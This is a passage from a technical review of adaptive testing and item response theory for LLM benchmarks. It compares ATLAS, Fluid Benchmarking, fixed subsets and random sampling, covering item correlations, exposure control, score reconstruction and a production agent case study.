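Including several versions of the same problem can make a test score much less precise. GSM-Symbolic turns grade-school mathematics problems into templates and generates many versions of each. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on sets of 100 of these problems. The standard deviation of the score between sets was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, 3.9 with 50 templates and two versions of each, and 9.2 with ten templates and ten versions of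 each. The usual 95% confidence interval, calculated as if all problems were independent, contained the true score in 99% of the sets with 100 templates but only 51% of those with ten.

The formula for repeated answers also applies to versions of the same template, with K as the number of versions and r as the correlation between them. In Qiu's pilot data r was 0.74, so ten versions give about as much information as 1.3 unrelated problems.

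That figure would overstate the damage in an adaptive test, because versions of a hard template are all hard and the calibrated difficulties already account for this. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks from 12 code repositories, the median share of variance between repositories was only 0.034, and it fell to 0.012 once Qiu controlled for task difficulty. The same caution applies to Miller's figures. Allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading benchmark, and allowing for translations of the same question nearly doubled it on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark.

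For an adaptive test, the relevant correlation between items is the one that remains after accounting for ability, which Yen's Q3 measures. Li and colleagues found that Q3 exceeded 0.20 for 1.0% of item pairs on HellaSwag and 1.1% on ARC, and suggested that shared templates or topics were the likely cause. Because every item belongs to many pairs, an average HellaSwag item exceeds this threshold with about 56 of the other 5,599 items, and an average ARC item does so with about 9 others. ATLAS's strictest test uses 89 ARC items on average, and a random selection of that size would contain about 43 such pairs.

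It is not always best to exclude a similar item. Suppose the five-item bank also contained C′, a version of C with the same difficulty and discrimination. After the model has missed C, C′ appears to offer 0.69 units of information. If its answer has a leftover correlation r with the answer to C, it really adds

$$0.69\cdot\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

E would add 0.30, so C′ is the better choice if r is below about 0.39. At r = 0.20, C′ would still add 0.46, although the program would wrongly record 0.69. In a bank of thousands, an unrelated item is usually almost as informative, so excluding the whole family loses little information. Writers of human exams keep lists of "enemy items" that may not appear in the same test. Another option is to ask a whole family, such as all the questions on one passage, and score it as a single item.

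### Whether small correlations cap the information

Even very small correlations could matter if they affected every pair. Suppose n items each provide information I, and every pair has the same leftover correlation ρ. The covariances between answers then add to the variance of the log-likelihood's slope, and the effective information becomes

$$I_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nI}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

As n grows, this approaches I/ρ. With a correlation of 0.01, a test of any length could provide at most as much information as 100 independent items. The average Q3 may not be a reliable basis for estimating this ceiling. Using ATLAS's averages of 0.004 on HellaSwag and 0.011 on ARC would give ceilings of 250 and 91 items.

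The algebra is correct, but a small bias in Q3 greatly changes the estimated ceiling. When abilities are estimated from the same n items, Q3 averages about −1/(n − 1) even if the items are independent. Li and colleagues calibrated HellaSwag in blocks of about 112 items, so this bias would be about −0.009 if they also computed Q3 from abilities estimated within a block. Correcting for it would raise the average correlation from 0.004 to 0.013 and lower the ceiling from 250 items to 77.

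Assuming one correlation for all pairs ignores how the correlations are grouped. The response model represents a tendency to do well on every item in the bank as ability, so the fit absorbs most of any correlation that all items share. The remaining correlations tend to be within groups of similar items. A test that takes one item from each group loses almost no information to them, while a test made of 20 versions of one template loses nearly all of it, and the average correlation does not distinguish the two.

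In the ARC results, for example, with ρ = 0.011, the true standard error of an 89-item test should be 40% larger than the reported one, but the observed gap from the full-bank estimate was close to what the reported standard error implies. An error that affects the whole bank would not show up in that comparison, since the full-bank estimate would share it. Any ceiling of this kind therefore limits how well the bank measures some wider ability, not how closely a short test can match the full-bank score.

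A good fit between the formula and real data would not prove that shared sources caused the extra variation either. On MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, Qiu treated combinations of subject and difficulty level as if they were shared sources. The formula predicted that concentrating on a few combinations would multiply the standard deviation by 3.14, and the measured factor was 2.87. But the standard deviation rose because the mix of subjects and levels changed from one draw to the next.

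### Testing the same model again

Exclusion also matters between two tests of the same model. Hofmann and colleagues' system always starts from the same ability and picks the most informative item. If the model's answers are also deterministic, a second test asks the same items in the same order and arrives at the same estimate. The two estimates would agree perfectly even if they were wrong by a full unit, so their agreement is not evidence of reliability. If the answers are sampled, a retest shows some of the sampling noise but little of the error due to the choice of items.

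*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* distinguishes consistency across runs of the same prompt from consistency across prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. An adaptive test also needs to be consistent across items. To check this, an evaluator can run a second test that excludes every item from the first and starts again from the original prior. If both tests stop at a standard error of 0.3 and that standard error is accurate, the two estimates should differ by 0.34 on average. A much larger average difference over a few dozen models would show that the standard error is too small. If half the items in the second test are repeated from the first, a deterministic model will give the same answers to them, so the differences shrink by about 30% and the test looks more reliable than it is.

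Li and colleagues split each of ATLAS's item banks into random halves and ranked the models by ability on each half. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.977 on ARC to 0.996 on HellaSwag. But each half contained hundreds or thousands of items, so this does not show how closely two adaptive tests of 40 items would agree.

When the aim is to measure a change between two versions of a model, it is better to reuse items than to choose fresh ones, because any quirks the versions share then cancel out in the difference between their scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical standard errors for the difference between two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They are 6 percentage points if the analysis ignores the pairing of items, 4 if it uses the pairing, and 1 to 2 if it also averages repeated answers. Averaging repeated answers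 is most useful in paired comparisons, because pairing has already removed much of the variance that comes from the choice of items. For two versions of a model trained from the same checkpoint, the standard error on SWE-bench Verified due to the choice of items was about a sixth of that due to randomness in the models' answers. Successive checkpoints may therefore be easier to compare on the same items, even if that makes each ability estimate less accurate.

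Excluding items between tests reduces precision, especially in a small bank. Yasuda, Hull and colleagues (2024), in *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory*, simulated students who took nine short tests during a physics course, all drawn from the same 30 items. Without limits, four items with high discrimination appeared on nearly every five-item test, and 24 items hardly appeared. Yasuda and colleagues then limited how often a student could see the same item and set quotas for five topics. With five items per test and a limit of three appearances, the root mean squared error rose from 0.277 to 0.317, or 14%. With ten items and a limit of five, it rose by 8%. With 15 items and a limit of nine, it did not change, but an item can appear at most nine times in nine tests, so only the quotas had any effect on which items were chosen.

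### Limiting how often an item appears

Evaluators can limit each item's exposure rate, the share of tested models that receive it. Without limits, maximum-information selection uses only a small part of the bank. Su, Choe and Chang (2025), in *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing*, ran this method on a 120-item personality questionnaire. At a given level of ability, 100 simulated sessions of five items used only eight different items in total, and sessions of 20 items used 25.

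ATLAS spreads its choices by drawing each item after the first at random from the five most informative. In a large bank, the fifth-best item is usually almost as informative as the best, so this should reduce precision only slightly. If the drawn items provide 5% less information on average, the test needs about 5% more items. Every model receives the same first item, and the second comes from one of two lists of five, depending on whether the first answer was right.

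Li and colleagues report an average exposure rate below 12% and an overlap of 11% to 24%, where overlap is the average share of items that two models' tests have in common. They define average exposure as the test length divided by the size of the bank. On HellaSwag, at the strictest threshold, this gives 41/5,600, or 0.7%, but they report 3.9%. Their averages appear to leave out items that no model received. If so, dividing the test length by the reported exposure gives the number of items used at least once. Dividing the test length by the overlap gives the number of items that would produce the same overlap if the test used them all equally often. The last two columns of the table show both numbers for tests that stop at a standard error of 0.1.

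| Benchmark | Items in bank | Average test length | Reported exposure | Overlap | Items used at least once | Equally used items with the same overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 8.2% | 18.2% | 850 | 380 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 7.9% | 17.3% | 610 | 280 |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 3.9% | 11.3% | 1,060 | 360 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 7.2% | 21.3% | 970 | 330 |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 11.2% | 19.2% | 800 | 460 |

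HellaSwag's bank is more than four times as large as GSM8K's, but ATLAS uses it almost as narrowly. About four fifths of HellaSwag's items never appeared in any of the 386 tests. In MMLU subjects where every model answered the whole bank, exposure and overlap were both 100%. In small banks, even shorter tests overlap heavily. Tests of about 13 items from the 95-item business ethics bank still had an overlap of 44%.

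An average can also hide a few items that nearly every model receives. Sharpnack and colleagues therefore track the highest exposure rate of any item, which high-stakes exams commonly cap at about 20%. They also track the highest rate among examinees of similar ability, because a very hard item may be rare overall but appear in almost every strong examinee's test.

The Sympson–Hetter method enforces such a ceiling by giving each item a probability of being used once the rule has selected it. If simulations show that the rule selects an item in 50% of tests and the ceiling is 20%, the program uses the item 40% of the times it is selected. Otherwise, it moves on to another item. Limiting one item makes others more frequent, so the probabilities have to be adjusted over several rounds of simulation. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) notes that the method may do little to increase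 the use of items that the rule rarely selects.

Sharpnack and colleagues add a setting for how strongly selection favours information. The probability of choosing item j is

$$p_j\propto w_j\,r_j^{\beta}$$

where r is the item's expected information, w is its Sympson–Hetter weight and β sets the strength of the preference. With equal weights, β = 0 makes the choice random, and a very large β always picks the most informative item. If one item has twice the information of another, it is twice as likely to be chosen at β = 1 and 32 times as likely at β = 5. In 100,000 simulated sessions with a target ceiling of 1%, the highest exposure was between 1.09% and 1.24%. Both versions of the system in the comparison used the same exposure control, so the simulations do not show how much precision it cost.

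Su and colleagues compared random with maximum-information selection. Their rule favours items that should narrow the posterior distribution, and it used nearly every item in the bank even in five-item sessions. Accuracy was slightly lower in short tests and almost the same in longer ones. But the preference is very mild. If the posterior is close to normal, an item that would cut the standard error from 0.50 to 0.45 is only 11% more likely to be chosen than one that would not change it. On a bank of 5,600 benchmark items with widely varying difficulty, the rule would be close to random sampling and would lose much of the benefit of adaptive testing.

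A simpler scheme, from *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011), draws a new random sub-bank for each examinee. If each sub-bank contains 20% of the items, no item's expected exposure can exceed 20%, whatever rule selects items from the sub-bank. For HellaSwag, each model's sub-bank would contain 1,120 items. The scheme needs no tuning by simulation, which suits language models because the abilities of newly tested models keep changing. It works less well in small banks, where a random fifth may contain few good items for a given model.

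This randomness gives models different tests. Ling and colleagues note that this makes results harder to compare directly and to reproduce. Publishing each test's random seed and list of items would at least let others repeat it.

### Keeping the mix of topics

The most informative items may come from only a few topics. The random sub-bank can fix the proportion of each topic in the pool, but the selection rule may still select too many items from some topics. Yasuda and colleagues enforced their quotas during the test. Before each item, their program found the topic furthest below its intended share and chose its most informative item. Li and colleagues recommend balancing content this way, although the published ATLAS procedure does not include this step.

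Topic quotas would only reduce precision if a single ability fully explained the answers. They help when a bank mixes topics such as mathematics and programming, because the ability estimate then depends on which items the test draws. If the bank is evenly split between these two topics but mathematics items have higher discrimination and fill 80% of a test, models that are better at mathematics gain an advantage, and quotas of 50% for each topic would remove most of it. A short test cannot use very fine quotas, since 41 items cannot cover all 57 subjects of MMLU.

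### Leaked items and tuning to the test

A short test is more vulnerable than a full benchmark if the items it often selects have leaked into training data. Suppose a test has 40 items, all with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability, and the model has memorized ten of them. The model then gets 25 right on average instead of 20, which raises its estimated ability by 0.26. The standard error is still about 0.16, so it does not reveal the error. The same ten items would change accuracy on the 5,600 items of HellaSwag by about 0.1 percentage points.

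A developer can also deliberately tune a model to the test. Li and colleagues published ATLAS's code and calibrated item banks, so anyone can work out which items it is likely to choose for a model of a given ability. Drawing each item from the five most informative does little to make the selection harder to predict. Lowering the maximum exposure rate would force the developer to train on more of the bank, and keeping some items private would protect at least those items.

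Wrong answer keys can help expose memorization, because a model is unlikely to match many of them unless it has learned them. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with the key on 78% of the items they had flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38% for similar models. They could not tell whether the benchmark had leaked into its training data or whether its developers had tuned it to the benchmark. An adaptive test would probably miss this warning, because it rarely selects mislabelled items.

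An evaluator could instead give a model two sets of items with the same calibrated difficulties, one that the adaptive test uses often and one that it has never used. A model that does much better on the first set has probably seen those items or been tuned to them. The exposed items then need replacing, and Sharpnack and colleagues describe how to add new ones without a separate calibration study. Each new item starts with a range of plausible parameters predicted from its features, and the program averages the response curve over that range. The averaged curve is flatter, so the new item has less influence on the ability estimate until enough examinees have answered it.

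## How adaptive scores compare with full benchmarks and fixed subsets

An adaptive test produces an ability estimate, but leaderboards report the percentage of items a model gets right. The percentage correct on the adaptive test can't replace the leaderboard figure, because the test chooses items by matching their difficulty to the model's estimated ability. A strong model might solve 55% of its adaptive test and 80% of the whole benchmark.

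### Rebuilding the benchmark score

The usual solution is performance-IRT (p-IRT), which comes from tinyBenchmarks. It keeps the answers the model gave and fills in every other item with the predicted chance of success at the estimated ability:

$$\hat s=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{j\in S}y_j+\sum_{j\notin S}P_j(\hat\theta)\right)$$

A model's score on the full bank can be estimated by adding the number of items it solved to the sum of its predicted chances of solving the rest, then dividing by the total number of items. Suppose a model solves 22 of 40 items from a bank of 1,000, and its predicted chances of solving the other 960 average 0.80. Its estimated score is (22 + 768)/1,000, or 79%.

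In a short test, most of the score is predicted rather than observed. When ATLAS asks 41 of 5,600 HellaSwag items, the observed answers make up 0.7% of the score. Li and colleagues note that p-IRT has the smallest possible expected squared error if the response model is right, but the formula has no safeguard against a wrong model. The score also describes performance on the filtered bank, not the published benchmark.

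Using a single ability estimate in the formula adds a small error. On an easy item, the average chance of success over all plausible abilities is slightly lower than the chance at the estimate, because the curve flattens towards the top. With a standard error of 0.3 and a discrimination of 1.5, the difference is at most about one percentage point per item, and the errors on easy and hard items partly cancel out.

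A fixed subset can rely less on the response model. Its designers choose items to represent the benchmark, so a weighted average of the answers is already an estimate of the full score. Generalized p-IRT (gp-IRT) blends the two, giving the weighted average a share of

$$\lambda=\frac{\hat b^2}{\hat\sigma^2/(4n)+\hat b^2}$$

where b̂ is the typical error of the p-IRT score on earlier models, σ̂² is the variance of single answers and n is the number of items. With b̂ = 0.02, σ̂² = 0.2 and n = 100, the weighted average counts for 44% and p-IRT for 56%. The items in an adaptive test do not represent the benchmark, so the test has no such average to fall back on.

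### Intervals that hold when the response model is wrong

An adaptive test can protect itself from bad predictions if it draws items at random with known probabilities. The estimator from Hsu and Shekhar starts with the average predicted chance of success and corrects it with the answer to the item drawn. Averaging the correction over every item i that the program might have drawn, with probability qᵢ, gives

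$$\sum_i q_i\,\frac{y_i-p_i}{N\,q_i}=\frac1N\sum_i y_i-\frac1N\sum_i p_i$$

The selection probabilities cancel, and so do the predictions p once the program adds their average back. The estimate therefore equals, on average, the true score on the bank, however poor the predictions are. Better predictions narrow the interval.

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu et al., 2026) introduces Pro-Active Inference, a version for a fixed number of questions. In each round, the program assigns every question a selection probability, then draws one question and asks it. An earlier method by Zrnic and Candès went through the questions in a fixed order and could only ask or skip each one. Choosing from the whole bank lets the program ask informative questions early, which improves its predictions for later rounds.

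The interval covers the score on this bank, so it does not require the questions to be a random sample of what users ask. It also treats the model's answers as fixed. An evaluator who wants to know how the model would do on new questions, or on another run at a non-zero temperature, needs a wider interval.

A follow-up paper, *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), compares drawing questions with and without replacement. In a simple random sample, drawing without replacement reduces the variance of the estimate by the fraction of the bank sampled. A sample of 22.5% of the bank is then as precise as a sample 1/(1 − 0.225), or 1.29, times as large drawn with replacement. The paper gives a factor of 1.3 for MMLU-Pro at the same budget.

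ATLAS and the system from Hofmann's group do not draw items this way, so their rebuilt scores are only as accurate as their response models.

### Separating scoring from selection

Hofmann and colleagues' system, Fluid Benchmarking, differs from an ordinary random sample by reporting ability instead of accuracy and by choosing items adaptively. To separate the effects of these two changes, the group added a middle condition that estimates ability from randomly chosen items.

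They tested 467 checkpoints from the pretraining of six language models with between 2.8 and 65 billion parameters. Each checkpoint took six benchmarks, which gives 2,802 combinations. They used three measures:

- *Rank distance* is the gap between a model's rank on one benchmark and its accuracy rank on another that tests the same capability. They paired ARC with MMLU and HellaSwag with WinoGrande.
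- *Variation* is the total distance the score moves up and down between successive checkpoints, divided by its net change over the whole training run. A score that rises steadily has a variation of about 1.
- *Monotonicity* is the rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their scores. A low value can mean that the benchmark no longer registers progress.

| Measure | Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
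|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance (lower is better) | Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random items, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Adaptive items, ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Variation (lower is better) | Random items, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random items, ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| | Adaptive items, ability | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
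| Monotonicity (higher is better) | Random items, accuracy | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| | Random items, ability | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| | Adaptive items, ability | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

With 10 items, scoring models by estimated ability instead of accuracy reduced the rank distance by 5.9, and adaptive selection reduced it by another 4.0. With 500 items, adaptive selection reduced it by only 0.1. An evaluator who can run 500 items and cares only about ranking could therefore skip adaptive selection and still score by ability.

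Adaptive selection usually reduces variation more than ability scoring does. At 500 items, ability scoring alone slightly increased the variation in the curve, from 10.2 to 10.9, while adaptive selection more than halved it, to 4.9. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that scoring improves validity and selection reduces variance. Their figures support this from 50 items upward, but at 10 items scoring reduced the variation more than selection did (by 10.8 against 7.5).

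Li and colleagues provide separate evidence that ability scoring helps even without adaptive selection, using abilities estimated from whole item banks. Rankings on GSM8K and on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions correlated at 0.50 when models were ranked by accuracy and at 0.74 when they were ranked by ability. For college and high school chemistry, the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.90. Giving steep items more weight seems to make scores better reflect what related benchmarks have in common.

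Fluid Benchmarking with 50 items did better than full-benchmark accuracy on all three measures, with a rank distance of 8.8 against 9.1, monotonicity of 0.86 against 0.85, and variation of 6.5 against 23.8. The first two differences are tiny. The third is suspicious because full-benchmark accuracy has less sampling noise than accuracy on 500 random items, yet its variation is more than twice as high (23.8 against 10.2).

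The likely reason is that the measure divides by the net change in accuracy, which gives a very large value when a model's accuracy ends up close to where it started. A few such cases can dominate an average. With 100 random items, for example, the variation in accuracy averaged 49.7 on MMLU and 3.8 on HellaSwag. The results for single benchmarks are more convincing. Adaptive testing had the lowest variation on all six, including HellaSwag (2.0) and ARC (3.3, against 10.2 for accuracy on random items).

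Over the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level, while the adaptive ability estimate kept rising. Accuracy no longer reflected the model's progress because it already solved most of the items.

Estimated ability can also rise while accuracy falls. Amber-6.7B becomes less truthful during pretraining, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA drops. But when Hofmann and colleagues put all six benchmarks on a single scale, the model's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, because the fit gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general upward trend. Partly for this reason, they calibrated each benchmark separately.

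### Does item response theory make scores noisier?

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote of the "false promise" of IRT for language models. They applied the tinyBenchmarks method to models whose training runs differed only in the random seed, which controls the starting weights and the order of the data. The resulting scores varied much more between seeds than ordinary benchmark scores did. Madaan and colleagues therefore saw limited use for the method in comparing training recipes, since a developer could mistake a difference between seeds for a real improvement.

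Hofmann and colleagues reply that the problem comes from fixed subsets, not from IRT itself. In their tests, the 100 items of tinyBenchmarks gave a variation of 30.5, compared with 19.8 for accuracy on 100 random items and 6.1 for an adaptive test of the same length. They say metabench also raises the variation, but their figures support this less clearly. Its lists average 143 items and gave a variation of 17.9, between the values for 100 and 500 random items.

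The middle condition of their experiment partly supports Madaan and colleagues. With 100 random items, ability scores varied more than accuracy on GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and less on the other three benchmarks. On HellaSwag, switching from accuracy to ability scores tripled the variation, from 3.8 to 12.0. Scoring by ability can therefore add noise when the items do not suit the model, but adaptive selection removed that noise on every benchmark.

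However, Madaan and colleagues compared separate training runs, while Hofmann and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of the same run. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar abilities, so their adaptive tests tend to share many items, and any quirks in those items partly cancel out when the scores are compared. Two runs with different seeds would benefit in the same way if their abilities stayed close, but Hofmann and colleagues did not test this. Their results count against the general claim that IRT makes scores noisy, but don't show how well adaptive tests work for comparing training recipes.

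### ATLAS against fixed subsets

Li and colleagues compared ATLAS with 100 random items, tinyBenchmarks and two item lists from metabench. They measured error as the gap between each method's ability estimate and the estimate from the full item bank. At its strictest threshold, ATLAS had the smallest error on TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and ARC. On WinoGrande, its error was nearly the same as that of the first metabench list (0.155 against 0.152), and it used 70 items instead of 133. On GSM8K, the second metabench list had a clearly smaller error than ATLAS (0.096 against 0.150), but it used 249 items and ATLAS used 70.

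The comparison changes when measured by accuracy, which is what most people want from a short test. The table gives the rebuilt score's average error in percentage points, with the number of items in brackets.

| Benchmark | Random (100) | tinyBenchmarks | metabench, first list | metabench, second list | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 4.9 | 5.0 (100) | 5.4 (133) | 5.1 (106) | 4.8 (70) |
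| TruthfulQA | 2.1 | 2.5 (97) | 1.7 (154) | 2.1 (136) | 2.3 (48) |
| HellaSwag | 2.4 | 1.9 (97) | 5.0 (93) | 11.5 (58) | 2.0 (41) |
| GSM8K | 2.6 | 2.8 (100) | 2.2 (237) | 2.0 (249) | 3.9 (70) |
| ARC | 2.9 | 3.1 (99) | 2.7 (145) | 3.3 (100) | 3.2 (89) |

ATLAS has the smallest error only on WinoGrande, by a tenth of a point. Random samples of 100 items had smaller errors than ATLAS on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and ARC. ATLAS used fewer items, so a fairer comparison is with random samples of the same length. If all the error of random samples comes from sampling, these shorter samples would have errors of about 3.8 points on HellaSwag, 3.2 on TruthfulQA, and 3.1 on both GSM8K and ARC. By this estimate, ATLAS's error is much smaller on HellaSwag, somewhat smaller on TruthfulQA, about the same on ARC and larger on GSM8K.

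The WinoGrande results suggest a problem with the reconstruction itself. All five methods were off by about 5 points, whether they used 70 items or 133. Accuracy on 100 random items from this bank should be off by at most 3.8 points on average, so much of the error probably comes from the predictions. When Li and colleagues ran ATLAS with a 2PL model, which has no guessing floor, the error on WinoGrande fell to between 2.5 and 3.6 points.

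On ARC, removing the floor had the opposite effect. The tests grew from 89 items to 135 and the error in accuracy rose from 3.2 points to 6.8, although the error in ability fell from 0.084 to 0.076. An adaptive test can agree closely with the full-bank ability, which relies on the same curves, and still estimate accuracy poorly. An evaluator who needs an accuracy figure should choose the response model by checking rebuilt scores against real ones.

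Li and colleagues compare the methods using an information efficiency score, which multiplies a method's error by its number of items, both relative to 100 random items. ATLAS has the best score on every benchmark, but the formula favors short tests too much. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of items, so 25 random items have about twice the error of 100, yet would score as twice as efficient.

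The fixed lists do worst on HellaSwag, where the second metabench list missed ability by 1.57 on average and accuracy by 11.5 points. Li and colleagues scored its items with their own response model. When Hofmann and colleagues used metabench with its own scoring tools, its rank distance was almost the same as that of an adaptive test of equal length (8.7 against 8.6). Some of the error on HellaSwag may therefore come from scoring the list without its own tools.

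### A production agent tested every day

Yining She and Lei Lin's *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* is about an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its developers keep changing the models, prompts and tools. They test each version on 519 questions, and each run takes about three hours. The team had records of 574 runs over 52 days. They calibrated on the 287 runs from the first 28 days and used the other 287 to simulate shorter tests.

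They compared random samples, fixed subsets and two adaptive tests. To build a fixed subset of k questions, they ranked all the questions by difficulty, split the list into k equal groups and took the question nearest the middle of each group. One adaptive test used the Rasch model, with a single ability, and the other used a 2PL model with several abilities and D-optimal selection. The table gives the average error in the pass rate, in percentage points.

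| Questions | Random | Fixed subset (gp-IRT) | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

With 50 questions, the adaptive test with one ability was much worse than a random sample. It matched the random sample at 100 questions and beat it at 200. If the Rasch model had been right, the most informative questions would have beaten random ones from early on, so the poor early result suggests that the model did not fit well. This may be partly because all the calibration runs came from one agent. Success on a question that this agent passes half the time could depend mostly on luck, but the Rasch model would still rank that question among the most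 informative.

The deficit is large enough to make very short adaptive tests useless for estimating pass rates, because reporting the average pass rate for every run would be more accurate. The true pass rates had a standard deviation of roughly 9 points, judging by how well random samples of different sizes ranked the runs, so reporting the average would miss by about 7 points. The adaptive test with one ability missed by 10.9 points with 10 questions and 9.8 with 20.

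Allowing several abilities fixed the problem. That version had the smallest error at every test length, and its ranking of the runs was closest to the full benchmark's ranking. The methods converge as the test gets longer because p-IRT replaces more predictions with real results. At 200 questions, 38.5% of the score is observed.

The team also tried reusing old results for questions that the agent had almost always passed or failed in the previous week. This was less accurate than the one-ability adaptive test, with an error of 1.54 points when running 69% of the questions, compared with 0.60 points for the adaptive test when running 67%.

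### Why the team chose fixed subsets

Despite these results, the team deployed the fixed subsets, in sizes of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions, mainly because they are simpler. The team builds a subset once and doesn't have to update ability estimates or choose questions during a run. Developers know the workload in advance, and because every run contains the same questions, they can see exactly which ones a new version has started to fail. The existing evaluation system also runs questions in parallel, and an adaptive test would have needed extra software to run them in sequence.

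Fixed subsets are modestly less accurate than adaptive tests of the same length. A fixed subset of 300 questions has an error of 0.99 points, about the same as 200 adaptively chosen ones. If the fixed questions run in parallel, the extra 100 add expense but little time. Running 200 adaptively chosen agent tasks one after another, at two minutes each, would take nearly seven hours, more than twice as long as the full benchmark now takes.

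The subsets were also easy to maintain. Calibrating on a single day with 14 runs gave an error of 1.41 points at 200 questions, compared with 1.40 for the full four weeks. On five other families of agents, the original 200-question subset had an error of 1.47 points without recalibration. The team did not try the adaptive tests on these other agents. They also did not measure how often a short test would miss a real regression or block a good release, which may matter more to developers than the average error.

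Ling and colleagues list the delay from asking items one at a time among the main drawbacks of adaptive methods in general, and recommend reporting the number of items, model calls, judge calls and elapsed time separately. Most of the delay comes from waiting for each answer, so it is small for multiple-choice questions and large for agents. Choosing the items adds little, since ATLAS takes only 9 to 76 seconds per model to make all its selections.

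### Predicting benchmarks the model has not taken

Comparisons with a full-bank score always favour longer tests, since a test that includes every item matches that score exactly. Krumdick and colleagues avoided this by predicting results on items that the test could not include. They ran 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In each of 20 random splits, they calibrated on 55 of the models and tested the other ten.

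After 16 adaptively chosen items, their model with several abilities predicted a new LLM's accuracy on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. After 128 items, the error was below 6 points. Some of this error is unavoidable because they estimated the LLM's true accuracy from only 128 items per task, which by itself can cause an average error of up to 3.5 points.

As in the production study, modeling several abilities worked better than modeling one. Adaptive selection also beat choosing all items in advance, except at the largest number of items. At 1,024 items, the simpler method of fitting a separate linear regression for each task did better than the IRT method with preselected items. Taking token use into account made the largest practical difference, cutting the tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000.

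### Coding agents

Adaptive testing could save money on coding benchmarks, because each task can involve a long series of model calls and tool runs. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) adapted IRT to these benchmarks in *Agent Psychometrics*. Their model calculates an agent's ability and a task's difficulty from features of the agent and the task, so it can predict results for an agent or a task that has no evaluation data. Ling and colleagues list this approach among the adaptive methods that choose items by Fisher information.

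Such predictions could give an adaptive test a better starting point than an ability of 0, which would help when the test can include only a few tasks. They could also supply provisional difficulties for new tasks. However, Ge and colleagues cite evidence that flaws in widely used agent benchmarks can cause errors of up to 100% in measured performance. An adaptive test that reproduces the full score would also reproduce those errors. Coding tasks are also slow, so running them one at a time could cause delays that outweigh the savings, unless the program sends them in batches.

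### When random sampling keeps up

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) examines why random samples of benchmark items often do well and yet remain unstable. The standard deviation of a score from k random items out of N is

$$SD=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k\,(N-1)}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's scores on single items. The error shrinks as k grows, and it reaches zero when the sample contains the whole benchmark.

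This formula closely predicts the errors of the random samples in the production study. With σ = 0.41, it gives average errors of 10.3, 2.9 and 1.8 points for 10, 100 and 200 questions, compared with observed errors of 10.5, 2.9 and 1.8. Large samples from a small benchmark are accurate without any calibration, so other methods can improve on them only slightly. With 50 questions, the average error was 4.4 points, but individual samples vary, and about one in twenty would be off by more than 10.8 points.

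Random sampling also has an advantage when new models are much stronger than the ones used for calibration. Ling and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues in which methods based on earlier models' answers lost much of their lead in this situation, while random sampling remained competitive. A model's accuracy on a random sample is calculated without item parameters, so errors in those parameters do not affect it. It also becomes more precise near the top of the scale. With 100 items from a large benchmark, the average error is about 4.0 points for a model that solves half the items and 1.7 for one that solves 95%.

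An adaptive test has more trouble with models whose ability is above the range its item bank covers. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regularly refitting the item parameters with results from new models.

The advantage of adaptive selection should also depend on how much the items differ in discrimination. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* measures this spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean, and reports 0.97 for WMDP-Bio, which tests hazardous biological knowledge, and 0.46 for SimpleSafety. According to the paper, adaptive selection should help most on benchmarks like WMDP-Bio, where a few items are much more informative than the rest, and should do little better than random items scored with IRT on those like SimpleSafety. The medical bank fits this pattern, since its discriminations are nearly uniform and adaptive selection brought only a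 modest gain. A wide spread can also be partly an artefact of calibrating on few models.
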